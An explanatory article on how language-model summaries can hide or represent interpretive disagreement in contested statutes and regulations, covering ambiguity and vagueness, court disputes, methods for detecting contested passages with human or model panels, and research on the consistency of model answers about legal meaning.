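# How language models should represent interpretive disagreement when summarizing contested legal texts

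## Why legal texts have competing readings and what a summary does to them

Language models now write many summaries of statutes, regulations and other legal texts. *Legal interpretation and AI* (Janeček and Sartor, 2026) lists summarization among the tasks that lawyers give these models. Many legal texts contain passages whose meaning courts, agencies and scholars dispute. A summary can show the disagreement, or hide it by presenting one side's reading as the only one.

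### The texts and their interpreters

A statute is a law that a legislature has passed. In the United States and many other countries, a regulation is a more detailed rule that an agency issues under authority from a statute. In the European Union, a regulation is a kind of legislation that applies directly in all member states. Some of these texts open with a preamble, which gives the reasons or aims behind the rules. EU lawyers call a preamble's numbered paragraphs recitals. The legal weight of a preamble varies between legal systems.

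Anyone who has to act on such a text interprets it. Janeček and Sartor's list of interpreters includes judges, lawyers, administrators, legislators, and citizens trying to work out what the law requires of them. Courts have the last word when a dispute reaches them. Brannon's *Statutory Interpretation* (2023) traces that role in the United States to Chief Justice John Marshall, who announced in 1803 that it is for the courts to say what the law is.

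A *reading* is a meaning that a competent interpreter gives to a legal passage. A passage is *contested* when at least two readings have serious support among courts, agencies or legal scholars.

### Ambiguity and vagueness

An ambiguous passage has two or more distinct meanings. Janeček and Sartor borrow an example from earlier work on legal drafting: "Individuals with a degree in law and in computing may apply." This could mean that applicants need both degrees or that either one is enough. Someone with only a law degree qualifies only on the second reading.

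A vague passage has one meaning with an unclear boundary. The standard example comes from the Oxford legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, who in 1958 imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly keeps out cars, but Hart found no easy answer for bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles and airplanes. He called the clear cases the core of a word's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra. He called the underlying feature of language *open texture*, and according to *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024), he saw that doubt persists even after drafters add definitions and explanations.

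A word can be both ambiguous and vague. "Harmful", as *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) points out, can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and a reader who settles on emotional harm still has to decide how much distress is enough. A summary can usually give a short list of the readings of an ambiguous sentence, but for a vague one it can only describe the clear cases and indicate where doubt begins.

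In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) criticized Hart's picture, denying that words have a core meaning that holds regardless of a rule's purpose. Suppose some local patriots want to mount a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial, and their opponents cite the rule against vehicles. The truck is a vehicle by any dictionary definition, but that doesn't settle whether the rule keeps it out. If Fuller is right, a passage that looks clear when someone summarizes it can become contested later, when an unexpected case comes up.

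### Why drafters leave gaps and interpreters differ

Legislators sometimes leave a law unclear so that they can agree on it. Gluck and Bressman, in *Statutory Interpretation from the Inside*, surveyed 137 congressional staffers from both parties and both chambers. Nearly all (99%) named the need for consensus as a reason statutes are ambiguous, according to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review one another's work. The complexity of the issue came next at 93%, then lack of time at 92% and the wish to leave decisions to agencies at 91%. When the staffers answered, US courts still deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, so fewer staffers may give the last reason now.

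Legislators also write words like "reasonable" or "fair" into statutes so that courts can decide case by case, as *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) describes. And drafters cannot foresee everything. Someone writing a park rule in 1958, for example, would not have had electric scooters in mind.

Interpreters read the same words differently because they give weight to different things. Brannon describes two main camps among American judges. Textualists keep mainly to the wording, while purposivists prefer the reading that advances the statute's aim. Fuller's essay illustrates the difference with a law against sleeping in railway stations. A passenger waiting at 3 a.m. for a late train nods off while sitting upright. A second man has brought a blanket and a pillow, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. The passenger is guilty if judges follow the wording, but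 if they follow the law's evident purpose, the guilty one is the man with the pillow.

Real courts disagree in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Law and Language* describes a 1951 English prosecution under a law against using a "vehicle" on the road without pneumatic tires. Lawrence Burr had put iron wheels on his chicken coop and pulled it behind his tractor. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they thought a chicken coop was not a vehicle. The appeal court reversed the decision, reasoning that Parliament wanted to protect road surfaces and that iron wheels damage roads whatever they carry. Both courts knew what "vehicle" means in English, so a dictionary could not have settled the case. They disagreed about what Parliament had done by using the word in that law.

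Interpreters also look at history (the record of how a text was passed) and precedent (earlier decisions on the same point). Even those who rely strictly on the wording can disagree, because the presumptions that judges apply to language (the "canons of construction") sometimes conflict. The Congressional Research Service's *Canons of Construction* (2025) describes two that conflict. One applies a qualifier at the end of a list to the whole list, while the other applies it only to the last item. The Supreme Court has used both in different cases, and which one fits depends on factors such as punctuation and how similar the listed items are.

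### Live disputes, settled disputes and mistakes

A legal dispute stays open until a court with the power to settle it does so. One example is the dispute over whether Section 1225 or Section 1226 of the US immigration statute governs the detention of Ricardo Barbosa da Cunha and many others. The government argued that Section 1225 applies and that it must therefore hold him without a bond hearing. On September 25, 2026, the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, declined to rehear the case, *Barbosa da Cunha v. Freden* (2026). Six of its judges joined an opinion that called the government's position "fanciful", while Judge Steven Menashi defended it in a dissent. The BL:UF counted nine of 11 federal appeals courts against the government in *The Supreme Court Will Hear the Case That Could Let ICE Detain* (2026). On October 1 the Supreme Court agreed to take up the dispute, as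 Roll Call reported in *Trump's immigration detention policy to face justices* (2026).

In a dispute over tariffs, the Supreme Court did settle which reading was correct. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property once he has declared an emergency. President Trump relied on those two words to impose tariffs. In the appeals court, four judges wrote that the Act authorizes no tariffs at all, and four others wrote that it authorized the ones he had imposed. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the Act gives no power to impose tariffs.

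The six justices reached that reading in different ways. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied partly on a presumption that Congress does not delegate highly consequential powers in ambiguous language. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought the ordinary tools of interpretation were enough, and Jackson would also have consulted the congressional committee reports.

A summary from January 2026 that gave both readings of the tariff power was accurate. The same wording in March would have been an *invented dispute*, a disagreement that a summary reports although the point is settled. (A summary could still mention the losing reading as history.)

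A reading can be reasonable even if it loses in court. The government's lost, but three justices accepted it. Other readings are plain mistakes. For example, the British statute on value added tax contains the words "VAT shall be charged at the rate of 20 per cent." A shopkeeper who thinks this allows the tax office to settle for 15 per cent has misread it, and there is no reason to include his view in a summary.

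Garner warns in *Ambiguity in Law* that disagreement alone does not make a text ambiguous, since lawyers and judges can be wrong. But he adds that persistent disagreement among careful readers is evidence of more than one serious reading. There is no sharp line between a weak reading and a mistake, because courts call a text ambiguous if it has more than one reasonable interpretation, and Garner notes that "reasonable" is itself vague.

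### How a summary chooses a reading

To summarize a text, a writer or a model selects passages, rewords them and shortens them. Any of these steps can settle a disputed point without the reader knowing.

A summary can favor one reading by leaving text out, even when it keeps the original wording. *A Comprehensive Survey on Legal Summarization* (Akter, Çano and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes extractive summaries, which copy sentences from the source, from abstractive ones, which reword its content. Suppose an extractive summary includes the rule banning vehicles from the park but omits a later section suggesting that the council was worried about engines. A reader would come away thinking that bicycles are probably banned.

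Rewording carries more risk. Suppose a statute says an agency "may revoke a license", and lawyers disagree about whether this gives the agency a choice. A summary that changes "may" to "will" presents one side's reading as the law.

Qualifiers are just as easy to lose. One of the statutes in the Congressional Research Service's account raises the penalty for people with an earlier conviction for aggravated sexual abuse, sexual abuse, or "abusive sexual conduct involving a minor". The Supreme Court decided that "involving a minor" limits only the last item. Two phrases that sound like fair summaries of this list would change its meaning. "An earlier sexual offense against a minor" adopts the reading that the Court rejected, and "an earlier sexual offense" drops the qualifier, which makes the third item broader than anyone argued for.

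Shortening a legal text tends to remove exceptions. In *LLMs Make Legal Advice Lossy*, Mitchell, a practicing lawyer, describes clients who paste his advice into a chatbot and read only the summary. His example is the rule that authors own the copyright in their works, which is fair enough as a general statement but dangerous for a business client, because in business the rights usually end up with employers and customers. Judging how much detail a client needs is one of the main services he sells, and the chatbot changes the level of detail without flagging the change to either of them. Mitchell doesn't count how often this happens, but researchers have measured such losses in other summaries.

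Human summarizers choose readings too, and courts take precautions. The US Supreme Court prints a syllabus, or short summary, ahead of its opinions, with a notice that a court official prepared it for the reader's convenience and that it is not part of the opinion. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term *ambiguity collapse* for cases where a language model settles on one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones. They think models make the problem worse than people do because the same tendency operates across an enormous number of queries, users are more inclined to take the output as the final answer, and there is no named author or appeal procedure through which to challenge it. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't estimate how often this happens. They also accept that a model often has to pick one meaning to be useful.

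Models can produce several readings on request. When Janeček and Sartor asked ChatGPT 5.2 whether the park rule covers bicycles, the answer covered several possible purposes of the rule and concluded "Often yes, but not always." This is only one conversation, and they had already identified the doubtful word. Someone who asks for a summary of a forty-page regulation usually does not know which words are doubtful.

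### Factual and interpretive claims

Consider a sentence that might appear in a summary of the emergency powers statute:

> Congress passed the Act in 1977, and it lets the President impose tariffs on imports.

The first half is a factual claim, and anyone can check the date against the public record. The second half is an *interpretive claim*, a statement about what a text means or requires. In 2025 judges were divided on it, and no record could have confirmed or refuted it. An authoritative answer has existed since February 2026, and the claim is wrong. The two halves are grammatically alike, and a reader who finds the date correct may well trust the rest.

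The writer could fall back on a second factual claim, that the Act contains the words "regulate" and "importation". This is safe, but it leaves out what most readers want to know. Some interpretive claims are also not in dispute. For example, nobody seriously contests that British law requires a 20 per cent tax.

### Three ways to present a contested passage

A summary of a contested passage can state one reading, flag the disagreement, or rank the readings. The detention dispute, as it stood in October 2026, shows how the summary's wording changes with each approach.

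| Option | What the summary gives | Sample wording |
|---|---|---|
| State one reading | A single meaning, without the others | "The government must hold these people without a bond hearing." |
| Flag | The fact that the passage is contested, and the main readings in no order of strength | "Courts disagree about whether Section 1225, which the government reads as ruling out a bond hearing, or Section 1226 applies to these people." |
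| Rank | The readings in order of strength, with or without probabilities | "Most federal appeals courts reject the government's view that Section 1225 applies and rules out a bond hearing. A minority accept it, and the Supreme Court has agreed to hear the dispute." |

The last row ranks the readings by how many courts have adopted each one. A writer could instead rank them by how likely the Supreme Court is to adopt them, which might change the order.

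## Finding the passages on which readers disagree

A writer can flag or rank the readings of a passage in a summary only after noticing that the passage is contested. Finding the contested passages in a forty-page regulation takes a search, which starts with the public record of court decisions, agency positions and legal commentary. If that record has little on a passage, the writer can ask a panel of readers to apply the text to test cases and see whether their answers differ.

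### Signs of dispute in the public record

Conflicting appellate decisions are the strongest sign that readers disagree about a passage. American lawyers call a conflict between federal appeals courts a circuit split, and according to *Ambiguity about Ambiguity* (Hamburger, 2020), the Supreme Court ordinarily takes a case only to resolve one. The Court's list of pending cases is therefore a quick way to find current disputes. But a split can take years to appear, because two appeals courts must rule on the same point. Some disputed passages never reach two appeals courts because the parties settle or the people affected can't afford to sue.

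A dissent can reveal a dispute after a single case, though legal scholars disagree about how much it proves. *Does judicial disagreement imply ambiguity?*, a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, argues that judges should learn from each other's votes only if they share relevant parts of an interpretive method. A follow-up post, *Trying to clarify the relevance of judicial disagreement*, separates two reasons why a textualist might still see ambiguity when a non-textualist disagrees: reasonable judges can differ about which method to use, or the colleague may have noticed something about the wording. For a summary writer, the passage is contested in either case because both readings have judicial support, and the summary can add whether the judges differ over the words or over the method.

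Relying on dissents also misses many disputed passages. Trial judges usually sit alone, so nobody can dissent. Garner points out that courts sometimes call a losing reading plausible and still decline to find the text ambiguous, so even a unanimous opinion may contain such a concession.

A court's statement that a text is "plain" is weak evidence that nobody disputes its meaning. *How Clear is "Clear"?* notes that this label often has important consequences. An American judge who finds ambiguity may, for example, consult congressional records or apply the rule of lenity, which favors criminal defendants. Judges therefore have reasons to choose the label for its consequences. Martínez (2025), in *Traditional and Computational Canons*, describes a longstanding question about whether judges who cite dictionaries and linguistic canons are looking for ordinary meaning or justifying an outcome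 they prefer.

Agencies sometimes change their reading of a statute. In the dispute behind the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, the Environmental Protection Agency had changed its definition of a "stationary source" of air pollution soon after President Reagan took office. Such a change is good evidence that officials found both readings tenable. Looking for these changes won't identify a passage that the agency has always read one way and the companies it regulates have always read another.

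Commentaries, such as treatises and law review articles, can cover points that nobody has litigated. But their authors write about what interests them or their clients, and one scholar's ingenious argument is not enough to show that a reading has serious support.

All of these signs take time to appear. On the day a statute is published, there are no decisions on it, no agency position to change, and perhaps no commentary beyond a few law firm notes. The writer therefore has to search the text itself for wording that tends to cause disagreement. Antonakaki and Ioannidis tried two ways of doing this in *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026), using the 20 laws that Greek members of parliament cited most often in 2025. A list of 59 phrase patterns, including "reasonable period" and "by Ministerial Decision", produced 214 hits. Meta's language model Llama 3.3 flagged 312 passages,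 mainly because it also picked out circular references and contradictory clauses.

Experts have not yet checked these flags, so they are only candidates. About 45% of the ambiguities came from vague terms. Another 25% came from provisions that leave the detail to a later ministerial decision. A summary of a new law should handle these provisions differently, because readers have nothing to disagree about until the minister decides. It should state that the detail is still to come.

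Garner's list of kinds of ambiguity can help with a slower search by hand. For each doubtful passage, the writer asks whether the doubt comes from a word's meaning, the grammar, what a phrase refers to, what legal act the provision performs, or the provision's role in the larger scheme.

### Asking people whether a text is ambiguous

The writer could also ask a few careful readers which passages they find ambiguous, but their answers depend heavily on how the writer asks. Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2010), in *Ambiguity about Ambiguity*, gave nearly 1,000 law students statutes and sets of facts, and varied the question. One example, reprinted in Litigation and Trial's *Univ of Chicago Professors and Judges Debate Ambiguity About Ambiguity* (2010), involved a federal statute that set a five-year minimum sentence for distributing more than one gram of a "mixture or substance" containing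 LSD. The defendant had 50 milligrams of LSD sprayed onto blotter paper, and together they weighed five grams. The students had to consider whether the weight of the paper counts.

When the researchers asked whether a statute was ambiguous as applied to the facts, the students' policy preferences strongly biased their answers. Students who strongly wanted one side to win were much less likely to see any ambiguity. When the researchers asked whether other readers would agree about the meaning, they did not find this bias. Their explanation is that the first question leads people to check how sure they feel, and people feel surer of a reading they like, while the second makes them think about what others would say.

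In *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation*, Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2011) report a follow-up survey in which they asked over 1,500 law students which reading of a statute was better, rather than whether the statute was ambiguous. They used disputes that had divided the Supreme Court. In one, a man had sold pornographic videotapes showing a minor, and the students had to decide whether the word "knowingly" in the statute meant that he must have known her age. The researchers told them to set their policy preferences aside, but most could not. Among students who strongly wanted the government to win, 85% thought its reading fitted the text better, compared with 11% of those who strongly wanted the defendant to win. Other students had to say which reading *ordinary readers* would prefer. Among them, 37% of those who strongly favored the government and 40% of those who strongly favored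 the defendant chose the government's reading.

Asking people how ordinary readers would read a text reduces the bias from their own preferences but doesn't always remove it. Farnsworth and colleagues measured both preferences and readings on four-point scales. Across all the cases, each one-point step in preference moved a student's own reading by about 0.53 points and the reading they attributed to ordinary readers by about 0.21.

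Another of their cases shows a limit that matters more for legal summaries, which is that a passage can look clear to ordinary readers while judges are divided over it. A drug dealer had offered to trade his gun for cocaine, and the question was whether he had "used" a firearm. Students on both sides generally agreed that ordinary readers would say no, but the Supreme Court had held, by six votes to three, that he had. Asking what a court would decide isn't a good substitute, because the students' predictions about courts again followed their own preferences. It is safer to put the question from 2010 to lawyers, asking whether other lawyers would agree about what the passage means.

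Litigation and Trial reports that two critics raised doubts about the 2010 study. William Eskridge, a scholar of statutory interpretation, objected that the survey repeatedly asked which reading was "better", which could itself invite students to bring in their values. Judge Frank Easterbrook pointed out that the judges in the LSD case had context that the students lacked, including the statute's different treatment of another drug, PCP. Even so, every judge on his appeals court and every Supreme Court justice thought the statute was ambiguous, and he was surprised that so many first-year students found it clear.

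Experienced lawyers may be less biased than students. The Cultural Cognition Project's *They saw a statutory ambiguity* describes an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues with 800 members of the public and 700 law students, lawyers and judges. Kahan's team found that the public's readings of statutes followed their cultural values, and the students' readings did almost as much, but found no such pattern among the lawyers and judges.

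### Having raters apply the text to cases

Another approach is to ask people to use the text, without using the word "ambiguous". *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method based on this idea, called DELTA, which needs a text, a set of realistic cases and a panel of raters.

Each rater answers two yes-or-no questions about each case: does the text permit it, and does the text prohibit it? The rater's verdict is 1 if the text permits the case and does not prohibit it, 0 if the answers are reversed, and 0.5 if the two answers are the same, in which case the rater counts as undecided. Dong and colleagues ask both questions because a text may neither permit nor prohibit a case. Their example is a classroom rule that students cannot use AI for homework, applied to a student who uses AI to quiz herself on the course material.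 The rule doesn't prohibit this, but it doesn't clearly permit it either.

Let *x* be the mean verdict of the panel on one case. If someone drew two verdicts at random from the panel, the chance that they conflict would be 2*x*(1 − *x*), which is never more than one half. Doubling it gives a score between 0 and 1:

*d* = 4*x*(1 − *x*)

The score is the sum of two parts. The within-rater part, the average of 4*x*ₖ(1 − *x*ₖ) where *x*ₖ is rater *k*'s verdict, measures how undecided the individual raters are. The between-rater part, four times the variance of the verdicts, measures how far the raters differ from one another.

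Suppose ten people apply the rule against vehicles in the park to an electric scooter. Seven say "permitted" and three say "prohibited", so *x* is 0.7 and *d* is 4 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.84. Every rater gave a definite verdict, so the between-rater part is the whole 0.84. If all ten are undecided, *x* is 0.5 and *d* is 1.0. The within-rater part is then the whole score, because all ten gave the same answer.

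| Verdicts of ten raters | Mean *x* | Within raters | Between raters | Score *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten "permitted" | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Seven "permitted", three "prohibited" | 0.7 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Four "permitted", two "prohibited", four undecided | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Ten undecided | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

A panel that split five to five would also score 1.0, so a summary writer needs the two parts as well as the total. A high between-rater part suggests competing readings, which the writer can set out after asking the raters for their reasons. A high within-rater part suggests that the text is vague or silent on the case, or that the raters need more context. Dong and colleagues cite Chen and Zhang, who made a similar distinction. They reduced individual uncertainty by adding context, and reduced disagreement between people by having them deliberate. It makes sense,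 then, to show undecided raters the definitions and neighboring provisions before concluding that a passage is unclear.

The DELTA score for a whole text is the average of *d* over all the cases. It depends on which cases and raters the researchers choose, so they can use it to compare texts only if the same kind of panel has applied each text to the same cases. The scores for single cases are probably more useful to a summary writer, because they show which cases the raters disagree on.

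### Replacing the raters with simulated ones

Human panels are expensive, so Dong and colleagues also built a version with simulated raters. GPT-5 writes difficult cases by trying to find conduct that complies with one text and violates another. It also invents raters in opposed pairs, such as a university administrator and a student activist. A cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then plays each rater. In early trials, just telling a model to adopt an identity produced too narrow a range of answers, so the researchers had the model write a paragraph about each rater's values and concerns before giving verdicts.

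They tested this version against people in one domain, campus speech. They wrote 20 speech policies, from precise bans on incitement to platitudes such as "The university affirms its commitment to truth," and took 20 cases from records of campus controversies. Thirty American adults, split equally among Republicans, Independents and Democrats, applied each policy to all the cases.

The simulated panel's ranking of the policies by ambiguity correlated at 0.48 with the human ranking, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Dong and colleagues call this moderate, but it leaves more than three quarters of the variation in the human ranking unexplained, so a writer who relied on simulated raters alone would often look in the wrong places. The simulated ranking was already fairly stable with ten raters and ten cases, but a stable ranking can still differ from the human one, so adding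 more simulated raters wouldn't fix this.

Asking a model directly did worse. When Dong and colleagues had a model rate each policy's ambiguity from 1 to 7, the ratings correlated only weakly with the human scores. They also tried telling the model to imagine realistic scenarios and judge how far people with diverse views would disagree. This prompt performed poorly, although a similar question had reduced the law students' bias.

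A second test used 20 policies modeled on Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic. Ten sounded vague, but the researchers expected the simulated raters to agree on them. The other ten sounded concrete but contained a term that the two groups of raters understood differently. DELTA ranked the ten consensus policies as the least ambiguous, while direct ratings put the policies in nearly the reverse order. The researchers designed the policies to expose the weakness of direct ratings and wrote the simulated raters' descriptions to match. The test is good evidence that a model asked for a rating can mistake a vague tone for disagreement, but it provides little evidence on whether simulated raters read policies the way people do.

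Neither test involved statutes or lawyers. The human scores also depend on participants following instructions to apply each policy like a referee and ignore their own views, and similar instructions did not work on the law students. Some of the disagreement that DELTA counts as ambiguity may therefore be disagreement about whether the speech deserved punishment. A politically balanced panel stops one side from dominating the result, but it doesn't remove this problem and could even make the disagreement look larger.

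### Measuring disagreement in a panel of models

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, used language models as the whole panel. Their texts were 56 rules for chatbots, adapted from principles that Anthropic had published for its Claude models. Five open models read real conversations from a public collection and judged whether the chatbot's response complied with each rule. Their measure of disagreement is the entropy of the verdicts:

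*D* = −Σ *p*(*y*) log *p*(*y*)

*p*(*y*) is the share of the panel that gives verdict *y*, and the sum runs over the possible verdicts. With two verdicts and logarithms to base 2, *D* is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the panel splits evenly. In a panel of five, one dissenter gives 0.72 and a three-to-two split gives 0.97. A seven-to-three split among ten gives 0.88, close to DELTA's 0.84, so the choice between the two formulas makes little practical difference. DELTA's advantage is that it distinguishes raters who are undecided from raters who disagree with each other.

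At least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations for 20 of the 56 rules. The figure was over 85% for Rule 3, which requires responses to recognize a right to equality, fair treatment and protection against discrimination, and for Rule 47, which requires them to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". This may be partly because most conversations with a chatbot have nothing to do with either rule. A model that has to say whether a recipe complies with Rule 3 could reasonably answer yes because nothing in it is discriminatory, or no because it never mentions equality. Models could disagree about a statute for a similar reason if the test cases fall outside its subject.

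He and colleagues then wrote 12 instructions, based on legal practice, for how the models should interpret the rules. One is narrow and resembles textualism, one is broad and resembles purposivism, and ten are modeled on canons of construction. They tested the instructions on the five rules with the highest entropy, using 5,000 conversations. Entropy was highest or nearly highest when the models had no instruction. The effect varied by rule. Many of the instructions reduced disagreement over a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for Rule 47.

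Instructions designed to make models apply rules consistently can also help a summary writer find disagreement. If a panel agrees on one reading when told to follow a rule's wording and on another when told to follow the rule's aim, the dispute is about the method of interpretation, and the summary can present it that way.

In another experiment, He and colleagues built such a panel by giving a single model each of the 12 instructions separately, creating 12 interpreters. The five rules that divided these interpreters most, including those on torture, privacy and freedom of thought, were entirely different from the five that had most divided the panel of five models. The choice of panel therefore greatly affects which passages look contested.

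In the same experiment, a model rewrote the rules until the interpreters agreed. It changed a rule that responses must "discourage and oppose" torture to say that they must not "promote or condone" it, and the rule's average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. Most of the human annotators saw no substantial change in meaning. But a response that never mentions torture plainly satisfies the new rule and may not satisfy the old one. A writer should therefore run the panel on the original text, because the rewording in a draft summary may already have removed the disagreement.

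### Why agreement among models doesn't prove that a text is clear

Models that learned from similar data may agree because they share a habit of interpretation. He et al. found such a habit by selecting conversations in which the narrow and broad instructions led a model to opposite verdicts, then checking which verdict the same model gave without instructions. All five models leaned toward the broad reading overall, and it dominated entirely on two rules, one about existential risks and another about life and liberty. The narrow reading was available in all these conversations, but a panel without instructions would rarely have revealed it.

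The size of the panel gives less protection against missing a disagreement than it seems to. Suppose 30% of qualified interpreters hold a minority reading. Five interpreters chosen independently would still all agree about 17% of the time (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵), and ten would all agree about 3% of the time. Five copies of a model that always gives the same answer would agree every time. He and colleagues' panel falls between these extremes because it had two Qwen models, two Gemma models and one Llama model. Relying on one model is riskier still, because its answer can change with the wording of the question. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) argue in *Prompting from the bench* that nobody should treat models as authorities on ordinary meaning.

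Disagreement among models is a reason to look at a passage more closely. Skipping the passages they agree on could miss real disputes, because a passage with a circuit split or a reasoned dissent in the record is contested even if every model on the panel gives it the same interpretation.

### From a split panel to a contested passage

A divided panel doesn't make a passage contested either, since the raters may disagree about a point that courts have settled. Litigation and Trial gives an example from the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act. Judge Richard Posner wrote in 1997 that, read literally, the Act would cover every fraud case against a corporation that involved a pattern of fraud and some use of the mails or telecommunications. Courts had ruled this out by holding that an employer and its employees cannot form the kind of "enterprise" the Act describes. Posner admitted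 that this limit "doesn't emerge from the statutory language". Raters who saw only the statute could easily disagree about it, and a summary that presented their disagreement as an open legal question would be wrong. So the writer has to check each passage that divides the panel against the case law.

The writer also needs a threshold for flagging passages. *Ambiguity Is Ambiguous* (Marquette Law School Faculty Blog, 2009) quotes the Supreme Court's remark in *Dean v. United States* that most statutes are ambiguous to some degree, so a summary that flagged every passage with a score above zero would be close to useless. Neither Dong and colleagues nor He and colleagues offers a score above which a legal passage counts as contested, and DELTA scores from different cases and raters aren't comparable. A writer can instead rank the passages of one document by score, start with the highest, and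 check whether each side has support from a court, an agency or a scholar.

That check may find nothing for a new law. A panel of lawyers is then the best evidence available, and the summary should make clear that no court has ruled. We don't know how well such a panel would predict later litigation. The closest evidence comes from prediction markets, where people bet on events and sometimes argue about whether a contract's conditions were met. Dong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hall and Paschal in which a language model scored contracts against a checklist for clarity. When a disputed contract was paired with an undisputed one, the scores identified the disputed one about three times out of four. Hall and Paschal designed their checklist for those contracts, so a statute would need its own, and testing it would require records of where legal experts disagreed.

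## How far a model's own answers reveal a dispute

Assembling a panel takes time, so a writer with a deadline may prefer to ask one model whether a passage is clear. This works only if the model's answers vary on passages that lawyers disagree about and stay consistent on the rest. In most published tests, the answers don't follow this pattern. Consistent answers are poor evidence that nobody disagrees, though varying answers can still be a useful reason to check for a dispute.

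### Judge Newsom's queries

Much of this research responds to two 2024 opinions by Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. *Beyond Words* (Scher, 2025) recounts both. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, a landscaper installed a trampoline in a family's yard, and the parties disputed whether his insurance for "landscaping" covered the family's claim. The court decided the case on another ground, but Newsom wrote separately that dictionaries hadn't settled the word's meaning for him and that he had asked ChatGPT "as a lark". In *United States v. Deleon*, a robber held a cashier at gunpoint and faced a longer sentence if that meant he had "physically restrained" the cashier. Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for the phrase's ordinary meaning, ten times each.

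The thirty answers in *Deleon* differed a little in wording, but they consistently required bodily contact or a physical device. Newsom concluded that they shared "a common core". The court, however, adopted the other reading of the phrase, holding that pointing the gun was enough, and Newsom joined its decision in full.

Newsom trusted the models because their training data ranges from novels to online comment threads and so might show how ordinary people use words. Purushothama and colleagues note that he was more cautious in *Deleon*, where he gave models an auxiliary role alongside dictionaries. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, replied that models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. They point to a reliability gap, because models don't always give consistent answers, and an epistemic gap, because even a consistent answer may not measure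 what people understand a text to mean. Both gaps also affect a writer who uses a model's answers to look for disputes.

### Where to look for a model's uncertainty

Researchers have looked for signs of uncertainty in a model's repeated answers, its stated confidence, and the probabilities it computes before answering.

| Signal | How to obtain it | What would suggest a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated answers | Ask the question many times, in the same words or in different ones | The answers split between "yes" and "no" |
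| Stated confidence | Ask for a number from 0 (certainly no) to 100 (certainly yes) | Numbers near 50 |
| Token probabilities | Read the probabilities that the model assigns to "yes" and "no" before it produces either | Two similar probabilities |

A token is a word or a piece of a word. Language models write one token at a time, and at each step they compute a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one. A setting called the temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most probable token, and this setting distorts the first signal. If the model assigns probability *p*ᵢ to option *i*, then at temperature *T* the software picks that option with probability

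*p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

where the sum runs over all the options. Suppose a model assigns 0.7 to "yes" and 0.3 to "no". The number of "yes" answers in 100 attempts then depends heavily on the temperature.

| Temperature | Expected "yes" answers in 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 84 |
| 1 | 70 |
| 2 | 60 |

The model and the question are the same in every row. Someone who saw only the answers might call the text clear at temperature 0 and disputed at temperature 2. Scher describes how this can mislead readers of the early experiments. Newsom found only minor variation among the model's repeated answers and took that as a good sign. The researchers Lee and Egbert found substantial variation and concluded that ChatGPT was inconsistent. All three judged the model by its displayed text without looking at the probabilities behind it.

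When a model is sampled repeatedly at temperature 1, the share of "yes" answers estimates the model's own probability of answering "yes". Jonathan Choi, a law professor whose work Scher builds on, therefore goes slightly too far in treating variation between answers as a mere artifact of the temperature setting. The writer has to know the setting to make this estimate, though, and ordinary chatbots usually don't display it.

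Setting the temperature to 0 isn't a good remedy for answers that vary between runs, because it hides the second most probable answer. *Rating Roulette* (2025), which studied models that rate generated text in fields other than law, found low agreement between ratings from repeated runs of the same prompt. With sampling turned off, a model gave the same rating each time it ran a prompt, but its ratings agreed less well with human judgment.

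Asking a model to state its confidence avoids some of these problems, but the stated confidence can be high when the answer is wrong. Arbel and Hoffman, who favor using models to interpret contracts, asked models to rate from 0 to 100 whether a loan agreement allowed early repayment. Scher reports that, over many runs, the models' ratings indicated that the agreement clearly ruled this out. The court in the real case had found the agreement ambiguous.

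### Changing the wording of the question

A model's answer can also change with the wording of the question, which researchers call prompt sensitivity. In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) set out to make chatbots give biased answers about the terms in Newsom's two cases. Extremely subtle changes to the question reversed the result. They call this danger "prejudiced prompting" and think a judge could do it unintentionally. Their experiment shows that reversals are possible, but not how common they are, because they deliberately looked for wordings that would produce one.

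Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) used Claude 3.5 to write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes from Arbel and Hoffman's work. According to Scher, GPT-4o gave one answer with complete confidence for some paraphrases and the opposite answer with equal confidence for others. Purushothama and colleagues point out that a number of the paraphrases changed the wording substantially, so some of this variation may be a legitimate response to different questions.

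Choi also asked eight models the same questions about ordinary meaning and compared their answers with those from a survey of 1,007 people. The models' agreement score was 0.051, so close to zero that one model's answer barely helped predict another's. The people scored 0.285, which is still far from consensus, so they disagreed on these questions too. But a single score for the whole set of questions doesn't show whether the models split on the same questions as the people, which anyone using models to find disputes would need to know.

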